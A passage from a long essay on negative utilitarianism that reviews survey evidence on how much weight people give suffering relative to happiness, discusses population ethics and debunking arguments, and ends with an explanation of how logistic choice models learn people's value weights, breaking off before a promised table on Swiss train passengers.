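The first factor is the number of happy people for each unhappy one, which is 75.6/24.4, or about 3.1. This equals the exchange ratio k only if falling in love is as good as torture is bad. If a participant thinks torture is three times as bad as falling in love is good, h/s is 1/3 and k is about 1, which makes her a classical utilitarian. The example of the guest who broke his wrist has the same ambiguity.

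Averaging the percentages also hides how far apart people's ratios are. Suppose one person answers 50 percent and another answers 99 percent. Their ratios are 1 and 99, but the mean answer, 74.5 percent, converts to a ratio of only 2.9. Someone who demands a world with no unhappy people has no finite ratio, but is averaged in as an answer of 100 percent.

An anonymous economist makes a similar criticism in an evaluation for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. According to David Reinstein's summary of the reviews, the evaluator calls it a statistical fallacy to say that "people believe" in a certain ratio when the average of many different moral positions may be nobody's position. The criticism is correct, and it matters most for rare views, which an average hides almost completely.

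### Weighing suffering more, or imagining it as worse

In Study 1b, Caviola and colleagues gave 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. A person at −1 or +1 feels only slightly worse or better than neutral. Each participant judged one of four worlds. If "mildly" means one step from neutral, as the scale suggests, we can calculate what a classical utilitarian would have answered and the exchange ratio that each mean answer implies.

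| Happy people | Unhappy people | Mean percentage of happy people required | Classical answer | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72 | Just over 50 | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65 | Just over 50 | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82 | Just over 99 | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62 | Just over 1 | 160 |

The answers moved in the right direction, but far too little. In the third row, the average participant would accept a world where 18 percent of people suffer in the worst way imaginable so that 82 percent can feel very slightly good. Classical and negative utilitarians would all reject that world. In the fourth row, participants wanted most people to be in the best bliss imaginable to make up for others who are barely below neutral. Each participant saw only one world, so no individual was inconsistent, but no single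 exchange ratio fits all four rows. Many participants probably compared the numbers of people and adjusted a little for severity.

The researchers had predicted that the asymmetry would be larger when both feelings were extreme. The means of 72 and 65 percent differed in that direction, but the evidence is weak because the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). If most people had a threshold between mild and extreme suffering, the difference should have been much larger.

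Study 1c was the best attempt to separate the weight people give to suffering from how intense they imagine it to be. The researchers told 278 people to assume that the happiness and unhappiness in the world were both mild and equally strong. They added that everyone in this world would consider an hour of one followed by an hour of the other neutral overall. The analysis excluded four people who did not accept these assumptions. The mean answer for a population was still 61.8 percent happy people, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one.

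The most common answer in Study 1c, however, was 51 percent, which is what a classical utilitarian should say if the world has to be better than neutral. In total, 37 percent of participants answered 50 or 51. In Study 1b, where participants weren't told that the two feelings were equally strong, only 19.6 percent gave those answers for mild happiness and mild suffering. So part of the asymmetry in the earlier studies probably came from participants imagining suffering as stronger than happiness. The other participants in Study 1c must have averaged about 67 percent, a ratio of 2 to 1.

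Some participants may have accepted the assumption that the happiness and suffering were equally strong, then forgotten it. After answering, 83 percent said they had treated the two as equally strong, and the rest were split almost evenly over which was stronger. The results were the same among the 83 percent alone. So at least some people seem to give more weight to suffering itself, although the average difference is modest.

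### One life or many

In Studies 1a and 1c, some participants judged a world where everybody has the same mixture of happy and unhappy time. When the feelings were extreme, they required people to be happy 75.0 percent of the time. When the feelings were mild and equally strong, they required 60.4 percent. Both figures are almost the same as those for a world where some people are happy and others are unhappy.

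This counts somewhat against Griffin's suggestion that the asymmetry arises between people and not within a life. If ordinary judgements followed his pattern, participants should have required less happiness when the same person had both the pain and the pleasure. But Griffin was writing about what could justify inflicting suffering on someone, while these participants only judged whether a world was good. Caviola and colleagues also suggest that people may answer a hard question about a population by imagining a single life with the same mixture of pain and pleasure. If so, the two groups were answering much the same question.

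The answers about a single life also bear on Ord's objection that negative utilitarians must condemn trades everyone would accept. Participants in Study 1c knew that the people in the imaginary world would call any period good overall if slightly more of it was pleasant than unpleasant. On average, participants still wanted 60 percent of the time to be pleasant. This suggests that many ordinary people are willing to overrule someone's assessment of her own life, at least in a survey about imaginary lives. A negative utilitarian can say that her view is less eccentric than Ord suggests, though this doesn't show that it is right.

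Participants' personal characteristics explained little of the variation. In Study 1a, women required 78.4 percent happiness and men 72.4 percent, which convert to ratios of 3.6 and 2.6. Women also required more in the next two studies, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. People required more happiness if they were more liberal (correlation 0.17) or more reluctant to relive their worst day in exchange for their best (correlation 0.11), but these correlations account for only about 3 percent and 1 percent of the variation. Participants' happiness, either at that moment or in general, made no detectable difference.

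### Adding a happy or an unhappy person

Caviola and colleagues did not find the same asymmetry when they asked about adding people to a world, although they had expected to. In Study 2a, 157 people imagined a million people at level 0 and rated the effect of adding one more on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 for "equally good". The mean rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 and 3.08 for adding someone at −100. These ratings are 1.06 above the midpoint and 0.92 below it, and the difference between those two distances could easily be due to chance.

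Study 2b had 369 participants and began with either an empty world or one with 10 billion people at level 0. In the empty world, participants rated the happy person 1.64 above the midpoint and the unhappy person 1.62 below. In the populated world, the figures were 0.74 and 0.86. Again there was no significant asymmetry. Participants could also say that the question made no sense or that they didn't know the answer, but fewer than 2 percent did.

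One possible explanation is that people judge a change to a world differently from the world that results. Another is that ratings like these are a poor measure of exchange ratios. A participant might think a life of agony is three times as bad as a life of bliss is good, and still choose "somewhat worse" for one and "somewhat better" for the other, because the steps on the scale have no defined size. An average could also look symmetrical because people who lean in opposite directions cancel each other out.

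The other Unjournal evaluator, Stijn Bruers, thinks the problem may lie in the first three studies, which asked how many happy people would make a world positive but never how many unhappy people would make it negative. Suppose someone thinks a world is clearly good when at least 75 percent of its people are happy, clearly bad when at least 75 percent are unhappy, and hard to judge in between. She gives happiness and suffering equal weight, but she would answer 75 percent in Study 1a, as would someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness. Philosophers who reject completeness think about some populations in this way. Bruers proposes asking the question in both directions, which would be cheap and informative. Until somebody does this, the case that most people give extra weight to suffering is weaker than the averages suggest.

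Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, tested whether people hold the view that a bad life would be a reason not to have a child, but a good life would be no reason to have one. Participants read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. According to Caviola and colleagues, nearly 75 percent thought that both a life full of suffering and a life full of happiness would be relevant to the couple's decision, while only 15 percent thought that just the suffering would be. Spears also found that, in at least some groups of participants, people who reflected more were more likely to count the happiness.

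The 15 percent are not all negative utilitarians. Someone can think that happiness is no reason to create a child and still think it very important to make existing children happy. The 75 percent figure doesn't rule out a milder asymmetry either, because participants only said whether each fact was relevant, not how much it mattered.

### Larger and smaller civilisations

The asymmetry returns when people judge whole populations. In Study 3a, 789 people compared civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. Some judged happy civilisations, others judged unhappy ones, and both groups also judged civilisations where everyone's life is neutral. In the mean ratings below, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger one.

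| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but preferred one of 1 billion to one of 10 billion. When the civilisations were unhappy, they always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly at larger sizes. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* infers that the public considers it more valuable to prevent a vast miserable population than to create a vast happy one. The Center, which advocates for this priority, also expects the difference to be at least as large, and plausibly larger, for populations spread across space.

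The first inference has some support, because at every population size the gap between ratings for neutral and unhappy civilisations is much larger than the gap between neutral and happy ones. The prediction about larger populations is less well supported, because participants also liked neutral civilisations less as they grew. As the populations increase, the gap between neutral and unhappy shrinks from 1.61 to 1.16, and the gap between neutral and happy shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23. Much of the growing dislike of large unhappy populations may therefore be a dislike of large populations of any kind. The researchers had told participants that there would be plenty of planets and no overpopulation, but several still mentioned crowding in their comments.

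Some answers don't fit any concern for total welfare. The median participant thought the ideal size for an unhappy civilisation was 100 people, when one might have expected zero. In Study 3d, participants compared a population of 1,000 people at a welfare level of −100 with one that had another 1,000 people at −10. They tended to consider the larger population better, apparently because its average is higher, although it contains more suffering and no more happiness. They did so whether they were told to rely on intuition or to reflect, though reflection weakened the preference slightly. Strict, lexical and weighted negative utilitarians would all say the larger population is worse, as would a classical utilitarian. But when asked in general terms whether it was good or bad to add people to an unhappy world who were less unhappy than those already there, participants said it was bad.

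### Pressing a button

People give much higher ratios when asked what they would do. In a pilot study, Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and X people who are generally happy, and to say how high X would have to be for them to press it. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, reports a median answer of 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each suffering one. That is more than thirty times the ratio in Study 1a, even though "generally suffer" sounds much milder than torture.

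People who press the button are responsible for the suffering it creates, and many think it is worse to cause suffering than to let it exist. Contestabile adds that responsibility may make them imagine the victims more vividly. The form of the answer could also matter. Someone who fills in a percentage has to write 99 to express a ratio of about 100, and 99 percent looks more extreme than "1,000 people". Caviola and colleagues say that in their preliminary studies, how the question was framed could greatly change the ratio.

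Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman had found even stronger resistance in a pilot study of 14 people, which they published in 2001. As Caviola and colleagues describe it, pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give someone else ten minutes of equally intense pleasure, and in the other it would give ten people a minute each. Everyone refused to press it. When asked how much pleasure or how many people it would take to change their minds, the lowest answer in the first version was 800 minutes. In the second version, all but one person said no number of people would be enough.

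Those refusals seem to fit Popper's claim that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain, but people may refuse for a different reason. Someone can believe that a minute of pain and 800 minutes of pleasure would make the world better and still think she has no right to impose the pain on a stranger. Fourteen people are also far too few to estimate how common the refusal is.

In November 2015, Tomasik surveyed 99 people on Mechanical Turk, where Caviola and colleagues later recruited most of their participants. He asked how many happy years added to their own lives would make up for being burned for one minute. *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare* reports that most people wanted many years and almost half would not accept the burning for any number. The Center for Reducing Suffering puts the share who refused at around 45 percent. With a sample of this size,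 the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and Tomasik says that others need to repeat the survey with different questions.

A rule against harming other people can't explain these answers, because the same person would have both the pain and the happiness. The answers are the closest thing in these surveys to popular support for a lexical threshold view. But it is easy to turn down a hypothetical offer, and people who say that nothing could compensate them for a minute of burning still accept some risk of burns when they cook with hot oil or drive to parties. These people may be expressing horror at the thought of the pain, or doubting that anyone could deliver the extra years, without having a settled view about what happiness can outweigh.

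A much larger poll included a question about what a future civilisation should strive for. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, reports the first 14,866 responses to a questionnaire that accompanied Tegmark's book on artificial intelligence, *Life 3.0*. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, roughly a third of respondents ranked "minimizing suffering" highest, making it the most popular aim. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble the public. Their rankings also don't show how much weight they give suffering relative to happiness. Someone who counts suffering only 10 percent more than happiness could give the same answer as someone who counts nothing but suffering.

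### How common each view is

The averages in Studies 1a and 1c, and the spread of answers around them, limit how many participants can have held an extreme view. For any set of answers with mean m and standard deviation d, the share of answers at or above some higher value t is at most

d² / (d² + (t − m)²).

In Study 1c, the answers about a population had a mean of 61.8 percent and a standard deviation of 12.7. A strict or lexical negative utilitarian should have answered 100 percent, because on that view even mild suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Cantelli's inequality uses the mean and standard deviation to put an upper limit on the share of answers that high. The limit here is 161/(161 + 1,459), so at most about 10 percent of participants can have answered 100. A ratio of 10 or more requires an answer of at least 91 percent, and at most about 16 percent of participants can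 have answered that high.

People who give absolute priority only to severe suffering would not show up in Study 1c, where the suffering was mild. They should have demanded 100 percent in Study 1a, where the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured. The mean answer there was 75.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 17.0, so at most about 33 percent of participants could have answered 100. The true shares could be much lower than these limits.

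Mild priority for suffering therefore seems to be the most common position. When happiness and suffering were equally strong, 37 percent of participants weighed them equally or almost equally, and at most 16 percent used a ratio of 10 or more. The remaining half or so used ratios in between, except for any who answered below 50 percent. At most about a tenth of participants gave absolute priority to all suffering. Absolute priority for the worst suffering could be anywhere from rare to fairly common, depending on whether one relies on people's judgements of worlds or their refusal to be burned.

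These rough figures apply mainly to American internet users, who earned 35 cents for each of the first three studies. The anonymous Unjournal evaluator doubts that their answers express moral beliefs, because nobody has experience of choosing between populations and the format may force people to think in a utilitarian way. In Study 3b, two populations had equal total happiness or unhappiness, but only 35 percent of participants in the happy conditions and 26 percent in the unhappy ones worked this out. Reinstein searched for follow-up research and found none, and he recommends new surveys in other countries with differently worded questions.

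The answers also give only exchange ratios, so they don't show how much the question matters to the participants. A participant who gives an absolute answer isn't necessarily a negative utilitarian, since she may be suffering-focused only in the broader sense.

Giving even mild priority to suffering can change whether the world's happiness appears to outweigh its suffering. Contestabile applies the survey ratios to the Gallup World Poll, in which people in more than 150 countries rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. He treats 5 as neutral and counts each step below it as suffering and each step above it as happiness. In data from 2005 to 2011, there were about 97 steps of happiness and 64 of suffering per 100 respondents. A classical utilitarian would call that balance positive, but it turns negative once the exchange ratio exceeds 1.52, as it did in Study 1c, where the ratio was about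 1.6.

That conclusion depends even more on the neutral point, the step of the ladder above which a life is worth living. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it is well below the middle, perhaps at 1 or 2. Moving it down just one step, to 4, gives 166 steps of happiness and 33 of suffering, and the exchange ratio would then have to exceed 5 for the balance to be negative.

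## Why the view seems important to some people and not to others

Many disagreements about negative utilitarianism have little to do with the exchange ratio. Two people who argue about how much suffering matters may differ about how bad the worst pain feels, whether anything besides happiness and suffering has value, or what the future will be like. Similarly, moving the neutral point of Gallup's ladder down one step makes the world look far happier without changing anyone's exchange ratio.

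### Imagining and remembering extreme pain

Few people have gone through torture, so most of those who say how bad it is are guessing. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) argues that they guess too low. He describes someone whose suffering is at −9 and who thinks it can't get worse, until she reaches −10 and later −100. In one study he cites, people who had not gone through social exclusion consistently underestimated the pain of people who had. Other research suggests that doctors routinely underestimate their patients' pain.

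Remembering past suffering doesn't help much, because the feelings attached to bad memories tend to fade faster than those attached to good ones, which psychologists call the fading affect bias. A man who passed a kidney stone ten years ago may remember that it was terrible without being able to recall how terrible. People with major depression seem to be an exception, since they remember bad things better than good ones.

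If Vinding is right, some people who find negative utilitarianism unimportant have made a factual mistake. Correcting it would raise their estimate of the pain and make them choose more like negative utilitarians, but it need not change their exchange ratio.

Vinding also thinks people overrate their own lives. He cites a pilot study in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger messaged students at random times and asked whether they would be willing to relive the moment just before. On average, they said no 72 percent of the time. Metzinger says the result cannot count as significant. A student might also say no to reliving a pleasant moment, such as a nice bus ride. Vinding's better evidence is a 2020 study, which found that people rate their well-being higher when they judge it as a whole than when they report on it day by day. But that doesn't show whether their lives contain more suffering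 than happiness.

### Valuing more than happiness

Other people may know how bad suffering is and still object to a theory that counts nothing else. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people would rather have humanity last 300,000 years with 1 million people alive at a time than last for less time with more people alive at once. The researchers take this as evidence that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond welfare.

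Ordinary people's judgements about human extinction fit that explanation. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which about 69 percent of 185 Americans and 70 percent of 143 Chinese participants thought it would be bad if humanity died out within a century. Between 6 and 9 percent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to fulfil a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought extinction was bad even if nobody suffered.

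Only the third of those reasons matters on the strict view. Someone who cares about human progress could agree with a strict negative utilitarian about every pain in history and still think that Smart's ruler would destroy something precious. More facts about pain would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether progress is good in itself or only because it makes people happier and relieves their suffering.

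### The same values and opposite priorities

People can also agree on what has value and how much, but expect different futures. David Althaus, who worked on the surveys with Caviola, separates values from expectations in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. A person's normative ratio, N, is the number of units of good she requires to make up for one unit of bad. Her expected ratio, E, is the number of units of good she expects the future to contain for each unit of bad. If happiness and suffering are the only good and bad things, N is the exchange ratio.

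Suppose Clara and Daniel both have an N of 10, and both expect 100 units of suffering if humanity survives. Clara also expects 10,000 units of happiness, so her E is 100, and she values the future at 10,000 − 10 × 100 = 9,000. Daniel expects only 200 units of happiness, so his E is 2, and he values the future at 200 − 10 × 100 = −800.

They can each fund one of two projects. The first would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. The second would remove 2 units of suffering from the future without changing that chance. The first is worth 1 percent of 9,000, or 90, to Clara, and −8 to Daniel. The second is worth 20 to both of them, assuming humanity will almost certainly survive either way. So Clara pays to prevent extinction and Daniel pays to reduce suffering, although their values are identical.

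Daniel's and Clara's choices don't show that he is a negative utilitarian and she is a classical one. A classical utilitarian with Daniel's forecast would also choose the second project, since it would be worth 2 to her and the first only 1. If Clara's N rose to 34, the second project would be worth 68 to her and the first 66. She would then switch to the second, while still believing that the future was well worth having. As Althaus says, what a person should fund also depends on practical matters, such as how much good each project can do and who else is already working on the problem.

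A strict negative utilitarian would not choose as Clara does under any forecast, because she thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering. For everyone else, the forecast can matter a great deal. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans how good they expected the future to be and how bad extinction would be. People who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). How bad they considered extinction was less strongly correlated (0.22) with believing that a new happy person makes the world better.

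The causation could also run the other way, since someone who dreads extinction may persuade herself to be optimistic. Schubert and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chooses the latter difference considers extinction uniquely bad, much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover. The results below cover the people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

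| What participants read | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A description of a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

The last group read that the survivors' descendants would live without war, crime or depression, and that human suffering would be "massively reduced". This description led most of the group to think that losing such a future would be the greater part of the disaster. The descriptions were assigned at random, so the groups' values should have been much the same.

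However, forecasts depend partly on values, so two people who predict the same future can sound like an optimist and a pessimist. Suppose both expect vast numbers of blissful computer programs. A hedonist may count the programs' bliss as good and arrive at an E of 1,000, while someone who sees no value in such programs arrives at an E of 2.

A person may not have a single N either. Althaus imagines a woman who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. Someone else might do the reverse. He suggests giving a few hundred people about thirty such dilemmas. If those who demand the most happiness in some dilemmas also demand the most in others, it makes sense to speak of a person's general ratio.

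### When extra weight changes a decision

Many people who hear about negative utilitarianism wonder what it adds, because they already want less suffering. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) points out that wanting to prevent suffering and promote happiness is common, and that utilitarians of any kind claim much more than that. A nurse choosing between two painkillers doesn't need an exchange ratio. People need one only when reducing suffering would mean less of something else they value, as when a city decides whether to allow a festival that will keep patients at a nearby hospital awake.

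Althaus suspects that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good. Almost everybody would agree that certain possible futures are terrible, but there may be hardly any that they would agree are wonderful. If so, a negative utilitarian can spend her whole life on causes that the people around her support, and they may never notice that her theory is unusual.

Vinding replies that this agreement is shallow. Most people say on reflection that reducing suffering is important, but few make it a priority in their own lives. He points out that 5.4 million children under five die each year, more than half of them from conditions that simple, affordable measures could prevent or treat. People also kill more than 150 million land animals for food every day.

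These are serious complaints, but a classical utilitarian could make them too. Saving a child from a painful death prevents suffering and usually gives her many happy years, so the case for saving her doesn't depend on an exchange ratio above 1. Kahane and colleagues put the median British donation to charity at £168 a year, when a tenth of the median salary would be sixteen times as much. People who give so little mainly disagree with both kinds of utilitarian about how much they owe to strangers.

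The exchange ratio matters more in choices about lives that don't exist yet, such as whether to spend money on making a larger future possible or on making a smaller one less painful. Almost nobody faces that choice in daily life, which may be why people who think about the far future often find negative utilitarianism important, while others regard it as an academic puzzle.

### A threat to what other people prize

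Someone can reject negative utilitarianism and still think it matters because of what its followers might do. Suppose a woman values conscious life so highly that she would rather humanity continue with a moderate amount of suffering than not continue at all. A strict negative utilitarian would rather it not continue. If he ever had the means to stop other people from having descendants, his theory could require him to use them and so prevent the future she wants.

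Hearing that such people are rare would not reassure her much, because even one with a great deal of power could do irreversible harm. Negative utilitarians can answer that they have strong reasons to cooperate with everyone else, and that most of them hold milder views than Smart's ruler. Knutsson and Vinding write in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics that the primary concern is usually severe suffering, not discomfort. On that view, a future whose worst pain was a stubbed toe would be safe, but any realistic future contains much worse.

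Low personal intensity gives better protection, though not in every case. Anna, who gives the strict view a weight of 0.05 and her family 0.6, would never use Smart's weapon, because it would kill her sister. But suppose she sat on a committee deciding whether people should settle other planets a thousand years from now. Nobody in her family would be alive by then and her own work would be finished, so her vote would depend on the 0.05 she gives the strict view.

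### Suspicions about both sides' intuitions

Each side also explains the other's beliefs with what philosophers call a debunking argument. Such an argument attributes an intuition to a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true, which gives people a reason to trust the intuition less.

The suspicion about negative utilitarians starts with negativity bias, the tendency of bad events to affect people more strongly than good ones. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* says that for most of us, no positive emotional event is worth equally long torture. The essay treats this as a reason to focus on suffering, but also mentions Carl Shulman's version of the evolutionary explanation that critics offer for Mayerfeld's joy drug case.

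Shulman doubts that the imbalance holds for every possible mind. He expects, by symmetry, that the most pleasure any arrangement of matter could produce per joule is equal to the most pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* objects that he gives no argument for the symmetry. It adds that energy efficiency is different from intensity, since the most efficient pleasure could be very faint. The reply also predicts that if future beings have to compete with one another, intense suffering could remain useful for motivating them. Someone could accept that prediction, which is about E, without changing her N.

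Vinding suspects bias in the other direction. People would like to believe that extreme suffering isn't so bad, or that something, such as heaven or a future utopia, will eventually make up for it. Metzinger adds an "existence bias", a drive to prolong our own existence almost no matter what, which evolution would have favoured even if life were mostly bad. People also like to think that the world is fair. In a 1966 experiment, participants who watched an actor apparently receive painful electric shocks, and couldn't stop them, tended to think less of the victim.

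Some people who have come through terrible suffering say that their lives were worth it, and they know how things turned out, which they could not have known at the time. But they speak after the pain has faded in memory, and Vinding notes that people prefer to tell of misery that led to some success. Nobody can ask those who died of their illnesses or killed themselves. Other survivors are convinced that nothing could make up for what they suffered, and heartbreak made a friend of Vinding's more sympathetic to suffering-focused views. Without a representative sample, such testimony is weak evidence for either side.

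Vinding admits that people who put suffering first can also favour evidence for their own view and conform to their friends. He thinks wishful thinking is an exception, because hardly anyone would wish for suffering to be so important. He is mostly right, but a person in despair might find some comfort in a theory that makes her despair look reasonable. *Short Review on Part I*, a reader's response to Vinding's book, criticises it for containing almost no comparison with possible biases on the suffering-focused side.

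Many items on Vinding's list also have little to do with the exchange ratio. For example, people don't care a thousand times as much about a thousand victims as about one, but the same is probably true of how they care about happy people. Such a bias explains why people do little about suffering, but it doesn't explain why they think happiness can outweigh it.

Caviola and colleagues told survey participants to treat happiness and suffering as equally strong, and participants still gave suffering modestly more weight. If we trust that result, negativity bias cannot fully explain the extra weight people give to suffering. Mogensen avoids comparing pleasure and pain directly by arguing from general principles, but those principles rest on intuitions about very large populations, where people's judgement is also unreliable. Both kinds of debunking argument give people reason to be less confident,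 but they don't establish which ratio to adopt.

### Agreeing with the view and doing little about it

Someone may accept negative utilitarianism, even in its strict form, and still rarely act on it. The surveys on extinction show a similar gap. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, 63 percent agreed. Another American sample ranked eight issues and put extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The first question was easier to agree with because it listed no competing issues.

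Changing what people say about a priority may not change the priority. Americans in one control group were asked how high the risk of extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and their median answer was 20 percent. The median was 9.5 percent in another group that first considered a risk to a single city of a million people. But the two groups hardly differed in how they divided limited resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare and homelessness. Similarly, a philosopher may persuade someone to accept a higher exchange ratio without changing how that person spends time and money.

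One explanation is that a person who endorses negative utilitarianism never actually held it. Kahane and colleagues note that people often cannot tell which principles guide their judgements, and that those who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract don't tend to reject the opposing rules about rights and duties. If this explanation is right, we would expect her to stop endorsing the view when she learns what it requires, such as sometimes harming an innocent person to prevent greater suffering.

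If she keeps the view even then, she may regard her inaction as a failing. Vinding would expect this of many people, since he thinks they avoid looking at suffering and underestimate how much they could prevent. If so, she would welcome an easier way to act, such as a standing order to a charity. Or she may think that one person can't make much difference, in which case a cheap and effective way to help should change her behaviour.

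A person might also give the strict view a low weight because she is unsure of it. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is true, she could give it a weight of 0.05, and more evidence or argument might raise that to 0.5. Anna's weight is also 0.05, but her reason is that she cares more about her sister. She is already convinced that no happiness makes up for suffering, so a better argument for that claim would not change how she spends her Saturdays.

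## How a model learns the weight a person gives to suffering

Anna gives her strict negative utilitarianism a weight of only 0.05, which her friends could estimate by watching her for a few years. A model learning a whole population's values has far less data on each person, sometimes only a handful of answers. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) proposed identifying a society's values, then estimating each person's weights, and finally combining them.

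Liscio and colleagues propose learning people's weights from their choices and the reasons they give for those choices, because direct questions often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what people do. Anna, for example, would tell an interviewer that nothing matters more than suffering. Her answer would accurately describe her exchange ratio but mislead anyone trying to predict how she spends her Saturdays.

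### From a choice to a weight

To learn from choices, a model needs a rule that connects a person's weights with what she is likely to choose. Most of the work described here uses the logistic choice model. It starts from each option's overall score, as in Anna's choice between the hospice and the party. The probability that she chooses option e over option f is

P(e over f) = exp(score(e)) / (exp(score(e)) + exp(score(f))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score(e) − score(f)))).

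For comparisons between two options, this is also called the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Each option's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50 percent chance. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 percent, 2 points to 88 percent, and 5 points to more than 99 percent.

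For Anna, her sister's party scored 4.8 and the hospice shift 1.1, so the formula gives a 98 percent chance that she goes to the party. Suppose she also divides a public fund, and painkillers score 10 for reducing suffering while a street festival scores 0. Neither affects her family or her work. With her weight of 0.05 on suffering, the painkillers lead by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which gives only a 62 percent chance that she picks them. But Anna would pick them every time, because the festival has no advantage in anything she cares about. The logistic model implies that a person who gives little weight to something also chooses erratically about it.

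To estimate the weights, a computer starts with arbitrary ones and calculates the probability that the model assigns to each answer the person gave. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an answer with a probability of 90 percent adds 0.11 to the total penalty, and one with a probability of 10 percent adds 2.3. The computer then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the total.

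A single answer fits a wide range of weights. On the scores used earlier, Anna prefers the party as long as her weight for suffering is less than 0.7 times her weight for family. If her family weight is 0.6, any suffering weight below 0.42 fits her answer, and 0.42 is more than eight times her true weight.

### Learning meanings and weights together

In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply the logistic model both to people's comparisons on each value and to their overall preferences. For each value, a neural network takes an option's features, such as its price, and outputs a number for how well the option serves that value. Together, these networks form the shared grounding.

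Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards can fail even when everybody's answers are consistent, though it would be simpler. Suppose Ben compares a clinic, a park and a concert hall. He ranks the clinic first, the park second and the concert hall third for reducing suffering, and ranks them in the reverse order for creating happiness. Overall he prefers the clinic, then the concert hall, then the park. Both groundings below match his rankings on each value.

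| Option | First grounding (suffering, happiness) | Second grounding (suffering, happiness) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Concert hall | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Park | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the clinic 0.6, the concert hall 0.4 and the park 0.3, which is Ben's order. With the second, no weights produce that order. The clinic ranks above the concert hall only if suffering has the larger weight, but then the park also ranks above the concert hall. If a computer fixed the second grounding before using Ben's overall preferences, it could not reproduce his order.

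The method therefore adjusts the meanings of values and the weights people give them at the same time, but it puts the meanings first. The penalty for contradicting people's answers about single values grows whenever the grounding agrees with those answers less well than the best grounding found so far. The computer can then search among the groundings that agree with the answers for one that also explains people's overall preferences.

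This affects the exchange ratio, because how much better the clinic is than the park at reducing suffering now depends partly on what people choose overall. The model could therefore describe either observer of the broken wrist as the one who multiplied a smaller pain by 3. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that weights also depend on the units in which the model measures each value. If it halves the unit of suffering, every measurement of suffering doubles and the weight has to halve.

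Their remedy is to ask people how much better one option serves a value, not just which is better. They prove that if the answers follow the logistic formula exactly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the learned scale differs from the true one only by an added constant, which never changes a ranking. For suffering, though, people would first have to agree on how to express how much worse one pain is than another, and Knutsson doubts there is any neutral way to do this.

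To find groups, the 2025 method repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the group whose current weights reproduce most of her overall preferences.
2. Adjust each group's weights, and the shared grounding, to fit the people now in it.

This procedure can get stuck in a poor arrangement, so the computer keeps several candidate solutions and occasionally changes one at random. It may dissolve a group and move its members into the others, or create a new group. It also favors weights that lead different groups to different choices, to help keep the groups distinct.

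### What train passengers care about

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 388 people in Switzerland who had each chosen between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The three values on the list were saving time, saving money and comfort.

With a single group, the learned weights reproduced 80.7 percent of an average passenger's choices, and nearly all the weight went to comfort. This rose to 81.5 percent with two groups and 84.5 percent with three. The three groups, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

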